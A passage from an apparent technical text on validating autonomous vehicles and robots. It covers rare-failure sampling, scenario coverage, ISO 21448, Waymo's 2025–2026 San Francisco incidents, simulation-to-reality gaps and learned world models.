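The engineer starts a batch of runs and stops each one that reaches level 1. Copies of these runs then continue with fresh random disturbances until some reach level 2, and so on. If there are six levels and a tenth of the runs succeed at each, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. For a 10% error, an idealised calculation gives about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all. That is many more than the 540 needed with a good sampling distribution, but the engineer does not have to guess one.

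Splitting requires a simulator that can save a run and restart it from the middle. The levels also have to reflect progress towards failure. If the most common collision involves a pedestrian who steps out while the gap to the truck is still wide, runs that would end this way never reach the early levels, so the method discards them before the pedestrian appears.

### Learned adversarial traffic

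In traffic, the disturbance is a long series of decisions by other drivers. Each decision whose probability the test changes multiplies the weight by a factor. Suppose another car would naturally cut in with a probability of 0.001 at some moment, and the test raises this to 0.5. The weight shrinks by a factor of 500 if the car cuts in and almost doubles if it does not. With 20 such moments in one run, a run in which nobody cuts in carries a weight of about a million. A single failure among such runs would dominate the estimate. Test traffic should therefore behave naturally nearly all the time and depart from natural behaviour only at moments when this is likely to affect whether the system fails.

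In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to attack the vehicle under test. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and the adversary learns nothing from it. The researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The simulated cars learned when to attack and with what probability, and importance weights kept the estimated crash rate unbiased. The researchers also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles. They reported that their method sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

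Later researchers have used generative models. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling* (2024), by Delecki and colleagues, trains a diffusion model in rounds to produce runs ever closer to failure, much as the cross-entropy method moves its bell curve. A diffusion model can represent several separate groups of failures at once. Delecki and colleagues found that theirs covered more of these groups than earlier black-box methods did.

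Other recent generators, such as *TrafficAlign*'s, do not track how likely their dangerous traffic is, so no one can convert their collision rates into crash rates.

### A missed group of failures

Suppose the system in the gust example also fails when a gust from the other side pushes x below −4.5. The true failure probability is then about 4.4 in a million. An engineer who knows only about the failures above 4.75 still centres the sampler there, makes 540 runs and gets an estimate of 1.0 in a million with an estimated error of 10%. The true value is more than four times as high.

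The error bar is so small because engineers compute it from the spread of the observed weights. The sampler would draw a value below −4.5 about once in 10²⁰ runs, so the missed failures contribute nothing to the estimate or its spread. Making 54,000 runs would shrink the error bar to 1% but leave the estimate just as wrong. The method is still unbiased in theory, because one of those rare draws would carry a weight of more than 10¹⁴ and correct the average.

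If the engineer knows about both groups, a sampler that draws half its runs around 4.75 and half around −4.5 needs only about 690 runs for a 10% error. Falsification can find these centres if it searches for different kinds of failure instead of collecting many examples of one kind.

Mixing in runs from the natural distribution is a common precaution because it keeps the weights from becoming enormous. It would not have fixed this estimate, because even if half of all runs came from the natural distribution, the engineer would need nearly 600,000 runs on average to see one failure below −4.5. Learned traffic can miss failures in the same way. An adversary that learned to cause crashes by cutting in may never brake hard, and the estimated crash rate can then be too low even though it looks precise.

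### How often each condition occurs

Every simulation method takes p(x), the natural distribution of conditions, as given. Engineers have to estimate it from data, and small errors in that estimate can outweigh the precision gained from better sampling. In the gust example, suppose the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, a difference of 10%. The probability of a gust above 4.75 is then about 8 in a million, nearly eight times as high as with a standard deviation of 1, but the sampling error calculated for importance sampling is still 10%. The failures lie in the extreme tail of the distribution, where engineers have the fewest measurements to check it against.

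Rare weather has a similar effect. Suppose a car fails on one trip in 10 million in ordinary conditions and on one in 1,000 in freezing fog:

| Share of trips in freezing fog | Failures per million trips |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |

The software is identical in both rows, but its failure rate could rise more than fivefold if a company moved it from one city to another. Even if a perfect simulator gave the exact failure rate in freezing fog, calculating the overall rate would still require measuring how often the fog occurs.

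Road data avoid the need to model p(x), because the cars meet conditions as often as they occur in reality. This holds only for the places and seasons in which the cars have driven. Waymo notes that its cities have little or no snowfall, so neither its own crash rates nor the human crash rates include driving in snow. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to operate without a human driver in Denver, where it snows every winter.

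## Covering the conditions the system will meet

More miles in Waymo's nearly snow-free cities would make the estimate of its crash rate more precise but give no evidence about how its cars handle a snow-covered junction. To prepare for a new condition, engineers have to identify it and build tests for it. Coverage is the share of listed conditions that the tests have reached. Leaving a condition off the list does not lower this figure, so 100% coverage of an incomplete list is easy to achieve.

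### From an operational design domain to scenarios

A domain such as "city streets, day and night, no snow" is too general to test. Engineers first break it down into a taxonomy, a structured list of everything that can vary. The international standard ISO 34503 divides the conditions for automated vehicles into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, light, data connections) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). Testers add faults. A small taxonomy, made up for illustration, could have ten factors with five values each:

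| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Road | side street, main road, junction, roundabout, slip road |
| Surface | dry, wet, flooded, icy, gravel |
| Weather | clear, light rain, heavy rain, fog, hail |
| Light | day, low sun, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Traffic signals | none, working, flashing, dark, police officer directing |
| Traffic | empty, light, dense, stationary, emergency vehicle approaching |
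| Other road user | car, lorry, cyclist, pedestrian, animal |
| Its action | continues, brakes, cuts in, crosses, stops |
| Temporary change | none, cones, closed lane, fire hose, crowd |
| Fault | none, dirty camera, failed radar, weak brakes, lost data connection |

One value from each row describes a situation, but a simulator also needs distances, speeds and times. Engineers therefore write each scenario at three levels of detail:

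- In words: a car cuts in on a wet main road.
- With ranges: the gap is 5 to 60 metres, the closing speed 0 to 10 metres per second, and the lane change takes 2 to 6 seconds.
- With numbers: the gap is 12 metres, the closing speed 6 metres per second, and the lane change takes 3 seconds.

In the last version, the cars would touch after two seconds if neither changed speed.

Recorded traffic can supply the ranges and show how often each value occurs. Engineers have to record the values together, because drivers tend to leave smaller gaps at low speed. Sampling gap and speed separately would produce many 5-metre cut-ins at motorway speed and too few in slow traffic. Recordings contain few crashes, so engineers also use accident reports, which describe dangerous situations in detail but not how often drivers got through them unharmed. Experts can add conditions that appear in neither source,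 though their estimates of frequency are often little better than guesses.

Language models now do some of the work of building driving tests. Zheng and colleagues describe two programs that use them. TARGET translates traffic rules into a compact formal language, checks the result and builds tests from it. SAFE builds tests in a similar way from accident reports, including their road sketches, and can vary the original crash.

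For a robot arm, the factors include an object's shape, weight and slipperiness, the lighting, the wear on the gripper and whether a person is within reach. Chemical engineers have long used the hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen with no flow, more flow, less flow or reverse flow. The team asks similar questions about temperature and pressure. Maintenance records show how often some causes of these deviations occur, such as a stuck valve. If the plant has a learned controller, the study needs extra entries for states that are rare in the training data, such as start-up and emergency shutdown.

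### Testing every pair of values

The ten factors have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At 30 seconds per simulation, running each once would take a single computer more than nine years.

Combinatorial testing requires only that every pair of values, such as fog with a cyclist, occur together in at least one test. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,125. A single test covers 45 of these, so at least 25 tests are needed. In practice ten factors need somewhat more, but 50 tests are enough and take 25 minutes.

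| Values that must occur together | Combinations | Share that 50 tests can contain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 100% |
| 3 | 15,000 | at most 40% |
| 4 | 131,250 | at most 8% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.0005% |

The case for testing pairs of values comes from conventional software. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failure reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and found that between 70% and 97% of the failures required only one or two particular values. In such programs, a failure often depends on one or two "if" statements. The percentages may not carry over to a neural network, which has no such statements and may miss a pedestrian because of low sun, a wet road and a dirty camera in combination.

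Tests can miss even a failure that depends on only two values. If the combination of fog and a cyclist causes a crash in one run out of ten, a single test will miss it 90% of the time, and engineers need about 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Each value also stands for a range, and a test may use a point in that range where the system works. For example, the simulator may set "heavy rain" to 10 millimetres an hour when the detector fails at 30.

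One condition can also prevent another from being tested. If a car does not set off in fog, it never meets the cyclist further down the road, although the record lists the combination of fog and cyclist as covered. Some combinations are impossible, such as an empty road and a car cutting in. A useful record therefore lists what happened in each run as well as what the engineers planned.

### Neuron coverage, scenario coverage and distance

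Neuron coverage tries to measure thoroughness inside the network. In its simplest form, it is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated above a chosen threshold. The two-neuron function from the discussion of network proofs shows the weakness:

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½)

Suppose y must never exceed 0.4. The test x = 1 activates both neurons, so coverage is 100%, and the output of 0 is acceptable. But at x = ½ the output is 0.5, which violates the limit. Coverage is no more reassuring for larger networks. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily lead to finding more faults, and they consider coverage weak evidence about the safety of a whole system.

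Scenario coverage is the share of taxonomy entries, or of scenario parameter ranges, that the tests have reached. Engineers can understand and fill a gap such as "no cyclists in fog". But the percentage depends on how finely they divide the conditions. A test in a single shower covers all of "rain" if rain is one entry, but only a tenth of it if rain is divided into ten intensities.

Distance measures don't require a hand-made list. A neural network turns each scene into a few hundred numbers, placing scenes it processes similarly close together. Engineers then look for test scenes far from the training data or from earlier tests. Image classifiers tend to misclassify such "surprising" inputs more often, so distance predicts their errors better than neuron coverage does. It is still a poor predictor of accidents. A pink lorry may be far from every earlier scene but easy to avoid. The network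 may also place a child half hidden by a parked car close to the ordinary street scenes it trained on, so engineers searching by distance would miss that danger.

In a research agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose measuring coverage by hazards instead. Tests should reach known failure modes, dangerous interactions between road users, and conditions close to the limits at which a safer controller has to take over. They give no experiment showing that this approach finds more failures, but it has the advantage that a gap in coverage corresponds to a danger someone can describe.

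### ISO 21448 and unknown unsafe scenarios

These measures all miss dangers that nobody has thought of and that the network does not treat as unusual. The car industry's standard for this problem is ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise without a broken part, because the design is inadequate for the situation or people misuse the system in foreseeable ways.

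ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers start with the known hazardous scenarios and look for the condition that triggers each one, such as low sun behind a traffic light. They can then improve the system or exclude the condition from the domain in which it operates. They must search for unknown hazardous scenarios through expert analysis, randomised simulation and long drives on real roads. Once they find a scenario, it counts as known and they can work on it.

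The standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but largely leaves them to choose the criteria. It gives no formula for estimating how many unknown hazardous scenarios remain. A year without finding a new one could mean that few are left or that the search kept covering similar conditions.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Statistics offers partial help. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 encounters and sorted them into kinds, and 40 kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind:

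kinds seen exactly once / encounters = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

To see why, we can remove one encounter from the log at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It is of a new kind only if none of the other 9,999 is of that kind, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 encounters.

The formula suits this problem unusually well because it works without a list of the unseen kinds. At 100,000 similar encounters a day, a fleet with that log would at first meet something new about 400 times daily. The estimate measures novelty, not danger, and most of these encounters would be harmless.

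Longer testing may not do much to reduce the 0.4% chance of meeting a new kind of encounter. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a large share of the probability belongs to a huge number of very rare kinds. Suppose the 0.4% consists of 4,000 unseen kinds, each with a probability of one in a million. Another 10,000 encounters would reveal about 40 of them and lower the chance of a new kind only to 0.396%. Halving it would take nearly 700,000 encounters.

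The derivation also assumes that the next encounter comes from the same source as the logged ones. A log from Phoenix gives no valid estimate for winter in Denver. Even in one city, construction sites move, people buy new kinds of scooter, and other drivers learn how robotaxis behave. Encounters also arrive in clusters. A power cut can produce thousands of dark traffic signals in an evening after months with hardly any, and if each is logged under "dark signal", the log will show no new type of encounter.

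### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis began to block streets. Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a detailed account.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. The first signals failed around noon but caused the cars no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

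Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, almost two per car. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area.

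Waymo had prepared for dark traffic signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, and that asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. A test with one car at one dark junction would have passed, because the trouble came from hundreds of cars needing confirmation from the same few people.

Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. Cars wait only briefly when 90 requests arrive each minute, but at 120 the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 55 minutes, 1,100 cars would be waiting if each had sent one request, and the last would be 11 minutes from an answer. The ten-factor taxonomy above includes dark signals, dense traffic and a lost data connection, but not the number of cars asking for help at once, so testing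 all 9,765,625 combinations would not have revealed this failure.

That missing factor could have been anticipated. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". He and Matt Wansley had already urged planning for remote assistants being overwhelmed. Waymo also handled the emergency badly once it began. City officials could not reach the company that evening until the mayor telephoned personally, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*.

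Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole district as having no power so that its cars there send requests less often. Both changes suit another power cut, but an earthquake or flood could cause a similar queue for different reasons. If the mobile network also failed, no request would get through. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders cannot work out how large an emergency the service could handle.

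### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

The crowds at San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks were predictable without a theory of rare events. Autonomous cars still obstructed traffic there despite advance coordination, according to transportation authority director Tilly Chang, who drew on a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie to the state (Chang, *Executive Director's Report*, 2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that the mayor wrote that the cars were struggling even before the show began. By the end, they had stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses behind them.

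Counts of the stranded cars range from about a dozen to the "dozens" in ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed severe congestion, large crowds and unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web (2026). Some cars idled until their batteries died, and tow trucks took hours to get through the same congestion. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a row of robotaxis at one junction waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. The two fireworks incidents in its title caused no reported injuries.

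Closures near a large event are to be expected, even if the individual closures may have been a surprise. The length of the evening and the interactions between Waymo cars are hard to reproduce in ordinary scenario tests. A simulation of 30 seconds or even 10 minutes is too short to run down a battery, and a test with one Waymo car and simulated human traffic cannot show one Waymo car waiting for another.

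For Fleet Week in October, San Francisco's transport agency kept robotaxis out of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on three days. Removing a condition from the operational design domain in this way is legitimate and probably the quickest way to deal with it. It works for an event whose time and place are known in advance, but much less well for a power cut.

### Emergency scenes, roadworks and a flood

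Four days after the fireworks, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles. NHTSA (2026) had found a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services over several months. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

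In its letter, NHTSA called the failures at emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a design that is not good enough for its conditions. It also rejected in advance the defence that these scenes are "edge cases". It is plainly right about that, because any city has emergency scenes every day and a developer can list cones and fire engines before the first road test. But the letter names no company and gives no counts, so readers cannot tell from it how often the failures occur or whether they come from detection, planning or slow remote help.

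A condition can remain hazardous after developers have listed and tested it. Earlier in 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide while it updated its software for construction zones. In November, California's vehicle regulator banned Waymo's cars from freeways after some had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and at least one had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide for a time, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). The developers already knew that roadworks were a danger, so in the terms of ISO 21448 this was a known hazardous scenario that the software update had not fully removed.

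*Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (SlashGear, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and temporarily suspended service while engineers worked on the software. Floods are a familiar danger to drivers in Texas, so the condition was foreseeable. The brief account does not specify whether the car failed to see the water or misjudged its depth. A taxonomy that records only rainfall would be unlikely to expose either error, because a road can stay flooded after the rain stops, and a car should respond differently to water 5 centimetres deep than to water 50 centimetres deep.

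### Sifakis's objection to simulated miles

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatic verification, thinks the whole approach lacks a foundation. In an interview with the Chinese business news service Yicai (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*), he considers an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident technically meaningless. In his view, simulated miles count only if the company relates them to real driving and states the weather, roads and vehicle configuration.

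His deeper objection is that self-driving cars have no theory for deciding whether tests have covered every dangerous situation. He holds that conventional software has a mature theory of this kind, and that without one, engineers have no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe on the strength of tests. He estimates that driving consists of about 15 kinds of manoeuvre. Engineers can verify each separately, but they also have to verify the combinations, which is harder because 15 manoeuvres allow 759,375 different sequences of five.

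Sifakis has an interest in this question because he is chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. He also overstates how much testing can establish about conventional software. Coverage criteria show that the tests have exercised the code, but a program can pass tests that meet those criteria and still fail on an input nobody tried.

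Developers answer by citing their record on real roads. Waymo ended its account of the power cut by pointing to more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety. This evidence has merit because cars in service meet even the conditions nobody has thought of. Developers can therefore use it to show that a fleet's average crash rate is low in the cities where it operates. Sifakis's conclusion is too strong when applied to that claim, which doesn't depend on a theory of coverage.

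The road record is weaker evidence about the failures in San Francisco. Crash statistics do not count blocked ambulances, as Streetsblog USA points out. They also work best when failures are roughly independent, but on 20 December a single power cut affected 829 cars in one evening. Estimates of how the fleet behaves in a citywide emergency depend on how many such emergencies it has been through, and a hundred million miles may include only a handful.

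Simulated miles lack even the advantage of meeting conditions nobody has thought of, and here Sifakis's criticism holds. A simulator can combine elements in unexpected ways, but someone has to supply those elements. If the simulator leaves out the queue for remote help, ten billion simulated miles will contain no traffic jam caused by that queue.

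## Testing whether the simulator can be trusted

A simulator that includes every relevant condition can still get some of them wrong. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does. If a car passes a test in simulation but would fail it on the road, engineers gain false confidence. If it fails only in simulation, they get a false alarm and look for a defect that does not exist. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use the terms "false confidence" and "false alarm" in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies that measured the gap or tried to narrow it.

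### Dynamics, sensors, other agents and scenery

The dynamics model calculates how a vehicle or robot moves in response to commands. Tyre behaviour near the limit of grip is hard to model for cars, as is contact with objects for robot arms. For drones, the difficulties are drag, the extra lift close to the ground and the air that the rotors push down. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026) adds that drones also lose performance at the interfaces between separately made hardware and software, which a better physics model would not fix. Engineers measure the dynamics model's error by sending the same commands to the model and the real machine, then comparing accelerations, turning rates and paths.

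*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real runs of a manoeuvre that turns a car to face the other way. The real car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees in its two runs, and the successful simulated runs averaged 181.6. But sideways acceleration in the 98 simulated runs reached 4.9 times that of gravity, or 10.4 times the friction limit, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. The real car reached only 0.51 of the limit. The simulator therefore predicted the turn well but would be no use for predicting a skid.

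A sensor model produces the camera images, lidar points or radar echoes that the software receives. Rain, spray and dirt are hard to simulate because they scatter light and hide objects in irregular ways. Engineers can compare simulated images with real ones pixel by pixel, but it is more useful to run the same detector on both and compare how many objects it finds. Three of the 235 studies used chambers that make artificial rain, fog or spray. Some tests leave the sensors out. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, allows idealised perception in its virtual tests, so those tests cannot reveal that a camera misses a pedestrian.

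Road users replayed from a recording behave realistically, but they do not react to the car under test. If that car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the car behind may drive into it. Simulated drivers that react avoid this problem but may be too polite or too aggressive. Engineers check them by comparing their speeds, gaps and accelerations with those in real traffic. Even when the averages match, the simulation can still lack rare behavior, such as a driver running a red light.

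Scenery includes the road's shape, markings, surface and lighting. A survey can confirm a virtual kerb's position to within centimetres, but it does not measure how slippery the road is in frost.

Timing affects all of these parts. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres during a computing delay of 0.1 seconds that the simulator omits. Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that the simulation engine often sets the order of calculations without anyone having chosen it. In the car-following study that used KeYmaera X, coarse time steps alone produced crashes that the theorem had ruled out.

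### Similar signals and matching verdicts

Two simulators can be equally accurate by these measures but differ in how often they give the right test result. Suppose a car must leave a cyclist at least 1 metre of space, and the simulator's positions are off by 20 centimetres. If the simulated car leaves 1.6 metres, the real car still passes. If it leaves 1.1 metres, the real car may leave only 0.9 metres and fail, even though the signals agree equally well in both runs.

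However, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that better image quality can leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error near a braking threshold can reverse a pass/fail verdict. Validation relies on these verdicts, but few studies have measured them. Of the 235 studies, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 96 compared behaviour or trajectories, and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Of those 34, 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates.

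*SimFusion* (2026) compared a fast simulator with a more detailed one and found that they rarely agreed on failures. They gave the same verdict on 78.5% of the scenarios for the driving software Autoware and on 62.3% for the motion planner FrenetiX, but mostly because the software passed in both. The software failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios, which is fewer than one in ten of those where it failed in at least one. The study included no tests with a real car, so it cannot show which simulator was right. The same limit applies to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, which counts a failure as genuine if three simulators agree on it.

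### The matched-run bound

A matched run is a test that engineers carry out twice under the same conditions, once in simulation and once for real. Here are made-up results for 1,000 of them:

| | Real pass | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 960 | 8 |
| Simulated failure | 22 | 10 |

The verdicts agree in 97% of the runs, but the simulator missed 8 of the 18 real failures. A simulator that always reported a pass would agree in 98.2% of the runs. The overall rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure when failures are rare, and Lambertenghi and colleagues call for researchers to publish the whole table.

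The table also leads to a bound on the real failure rate. Every run that fails in reality either fails in simulation too or is one where the verdicts differ, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(verdicts differ)

In the example, 1.8% is below the bound of 3.2% + 3.0% = 6.2%. False alarms cannot hide a real failure, so leaving them out tightens the bound to 3.2% + 0.8% = 4.0%.

To claim that the real system fails at most once in a million runs, engineers must show that the simulated and real verdicts differ at most once in a million runs, even if the system never fails in simulation. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, this takes about 3 million matched runs without a disagreement. At 30 seconds each, the real runs alone would take one car almost three years of nonstop driving.

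Each of those 3 million matched runs includes a real run. If the system passed every run in simulation and the verdicts never differed, it also passed every real run, which proves the claim without the simulator. The simulator reduces real testing only if engineers can argue that the agreement extends to situations or software versions they have not tested in reality. Retraining the network or replacing a sensor model can weaken that argument.

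Real tests also vary randomly. Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues point out in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation* that the proving-ground tests used as a reference contain uncertainties. If a car passes a test 90% of the time, two independent real runs will have different pass/fail results 18% of the time. The results of a perfect simulator with its own random disturbances would differ from real results equally often. The bound would still hold but be far too pessimistic.

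### What physics and component tests add

Engineers can avoid some matched runs by showing that the simulator's errors are too small to change the test result. In one simulated test, a car travelling at 30 metres per second begins to brake 70 metres from an obstacle. It slows at 8 metres per second squared and stops about 14 metres short. Suppose real brake tests on the same dry surface never measured a deceleration below 7 metres per second squared, and timing tests never showed more than 0.15 seconds of extra delay. In the worst case, the car travels 4.5 metres before it starts braking and another 64.3 metres before it stops. It still stops about a metre short, so the real car should pass too.

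This reasoning covers only the errors on the engineers' list. If the radar misses the obstacle entirely, good brakes will not help. Errors can also occur together, as when heavy rain hides an obstacle and makes the road slippery. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn for similar reasons that a simulator with accurate parts may still be inaccurate as a whole. Even a hundred brake tests above 7 do not rule out a rare stop at 5. Physics sets a firm upper limit on tyre grip, which exposed the impossible forces in the stunt simulator, but safety usually depends on the lower limit.

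Another approach is to start from real failures and replay them in the simulator. If a share m of them pass there, then

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) / (1 − m)

A simulator that misses half of all real failures therefore understates the failure rate by at most a factor of two, however rare the failures are. But a representative set of failures to replay is hard to obtain from a system that hardly ever fails. A system that fails once in a million runs needs about 10 million real runs to produce ten failures, which is more than the 3 million matched runs that replay would replace. Even if all ten reappear in the simulator, m could still be as high as 26%. Failures of older versions are easier to find, but the new version may fail in other ways.

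Simulation can also make an average measured on the road more precise. In the table above, the system failed 3.2% of the matched runs in simulation. If it fails 4% of a much larger set of simulated runs drawn from the same conditions, the matched runs were probably easier than usual, and engineers should raise the measured real failure rate from 1.8% to about 2.0%. This technique is called control variates, and Sim2Val, a method cited by Lambertenghi and colleagues, uses it. With the moderate agreement between simulated and real results in the example, 1,000 matched runs give as precise an estimate as about 1,190 real runs alone.

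### Paired tests of cars and drones

Published experiments include far fewer than millions of matched runs. For drones, one reason given in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) is that each real flight needs a charged battery and a safety pilot and may break the aircraft. The researchers therefore take all their statistics from simulation and treat the real flights as demonstrations.

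*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce six simulated faults with real drones. Four reappeared. The two that did not involved the geofence, a virtual boundary the drone must not cross, and the drone's failsafe behaviour. With so few cases, the true share of simulated faults that are real could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Because the flights tested only faults already found in simulation, they provide evidence about the simulator's false alarms but not about how many real faults it missed.

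*FlightDiffusion* (2025) reports tests of nine drone manoeuvres, each flown 20 times in simulation and 20 times in reality. The average success rate was 62.8% in simulation and 61.7% in reality, and the researchers call the simulation "a highly valid environment". But similar averages do not show that the same flights fail. If each simulated flight had been paired with a real one, these averages would be consistent with outcomes differing in anywhere from about 1% to about 75% of pairs.

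There is even less evidence for full-size cars. The stunt experiment had two real runs. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) simulated 9,726 scenarios in its first set of experiments and added a limited number of tests with a physical vehicle. Perception got worse in the physical tests, as it had in simulation, which supports the direction of the effect but not the simulated failure rate.

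### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Engineers can reduce errors in the scenery by rebuilding real places from camera and lidar recordings. In Gaussian splatting, a program represents a scene as many small, soft-edged patches and adjusts their position, shape and colour until they reproduce the recorded images. It can then render the scene from a new viewpoint. *PolaRiS* (2025) rebuilds robot workplaces this way and combines them with scanned objects.

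The method works best close to the recorded viewpoints. If a car swerves 2 metres out of the recording car's lane, the program has to show surfaces that no camera saw, and the recording does not contain other drivers' reactions. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a simulator can therefore match every recorded frame and still be wrong as soon as the controller does something new.

Robot arms are easier to test in matched conditions because people can reset the objects by hand. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), an operator lined up the real objects with simulated ones overlaid on the live camera image. The same policies then ran in simulation and on the real robot. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was at least 0.897 in the larger-scale comparisons, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

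### Learned world models

A world model goes further and replaces most or all of the simulator with a neural network. It generates the next images from the current images and an action. If the policy under test chooses its next action based on those images, the policy and the world model form a closed loop. Some developers replace only one part of the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, which generates a car's sensor data while a conventional simulator calculates the physics and traffic.

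Researchers mostly judge these models by whether policies that do well on real robots also do well in the generated world. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a model called HF-WM, and *ProWorld* (2026) and *PlayWorld* (2026) tested models of the same names:

| World model | Tests | Correlation with real success rates |
|---|---|---|
| HF-WM | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |
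| ProWorld | 3 policies, 4 tasks | 0.95 |
| PlayWorld | 20 real and 50 generated runs per policy | 0.88 |

These figures are impressive for choosing between policies. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends the models for ranking policies even though predicted and real success rates do not always match. The figures are much less informative about safety. If three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real runs and a model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is 1, although the model predicts only half as many failures as actually occur.

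The tests also have limits. HF-WM received the whole sequence of actions for each session in advance, so the policy could not react to mistakes in the generated video. Another AI model, GPT-5, judged from that video whether the task had succeeded. In 20 real runs, a PlayWorld policy with a true success rate of 50% could easily score from 30% to 70%.

*PiL-World* (2026) collects a verdict on each subtask from both the real and the generated run, but its agreement score is the difference between the two overall success rates. If five of ten subtasks failed in reality and the other five failed in the generated runs, the difference would be zero even though every generated verdict was wrong. A second, more revealing score measures how far a generated run gets before the first obvious error, such as an object vanishing.

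### Invented successes and rare weather

*ProWorld* describes a particularly harmful error, the "interaction hallucination". A gripper misses an object, but the model still shows it lifting the object. World models learn how videos usually continue, and robot demonstrations mostly show successful grasps. *ProWorld* therefore adds failed attempts from a conventional simulator to the training data.

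*DreamTrue* (2026) measured how much such errors distort success rates. A line fitted to the results of earlier world models predicts a success rate of 8.7% for a policy that always fails. The new model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The experiment measured error against another simulator, so the error against real robots could be larger. An error of 7 points may be acceptable when choosing between policies that succeed 50% and 80% of the time, but it is 70,000 times as large as a failure rate of one in a million.

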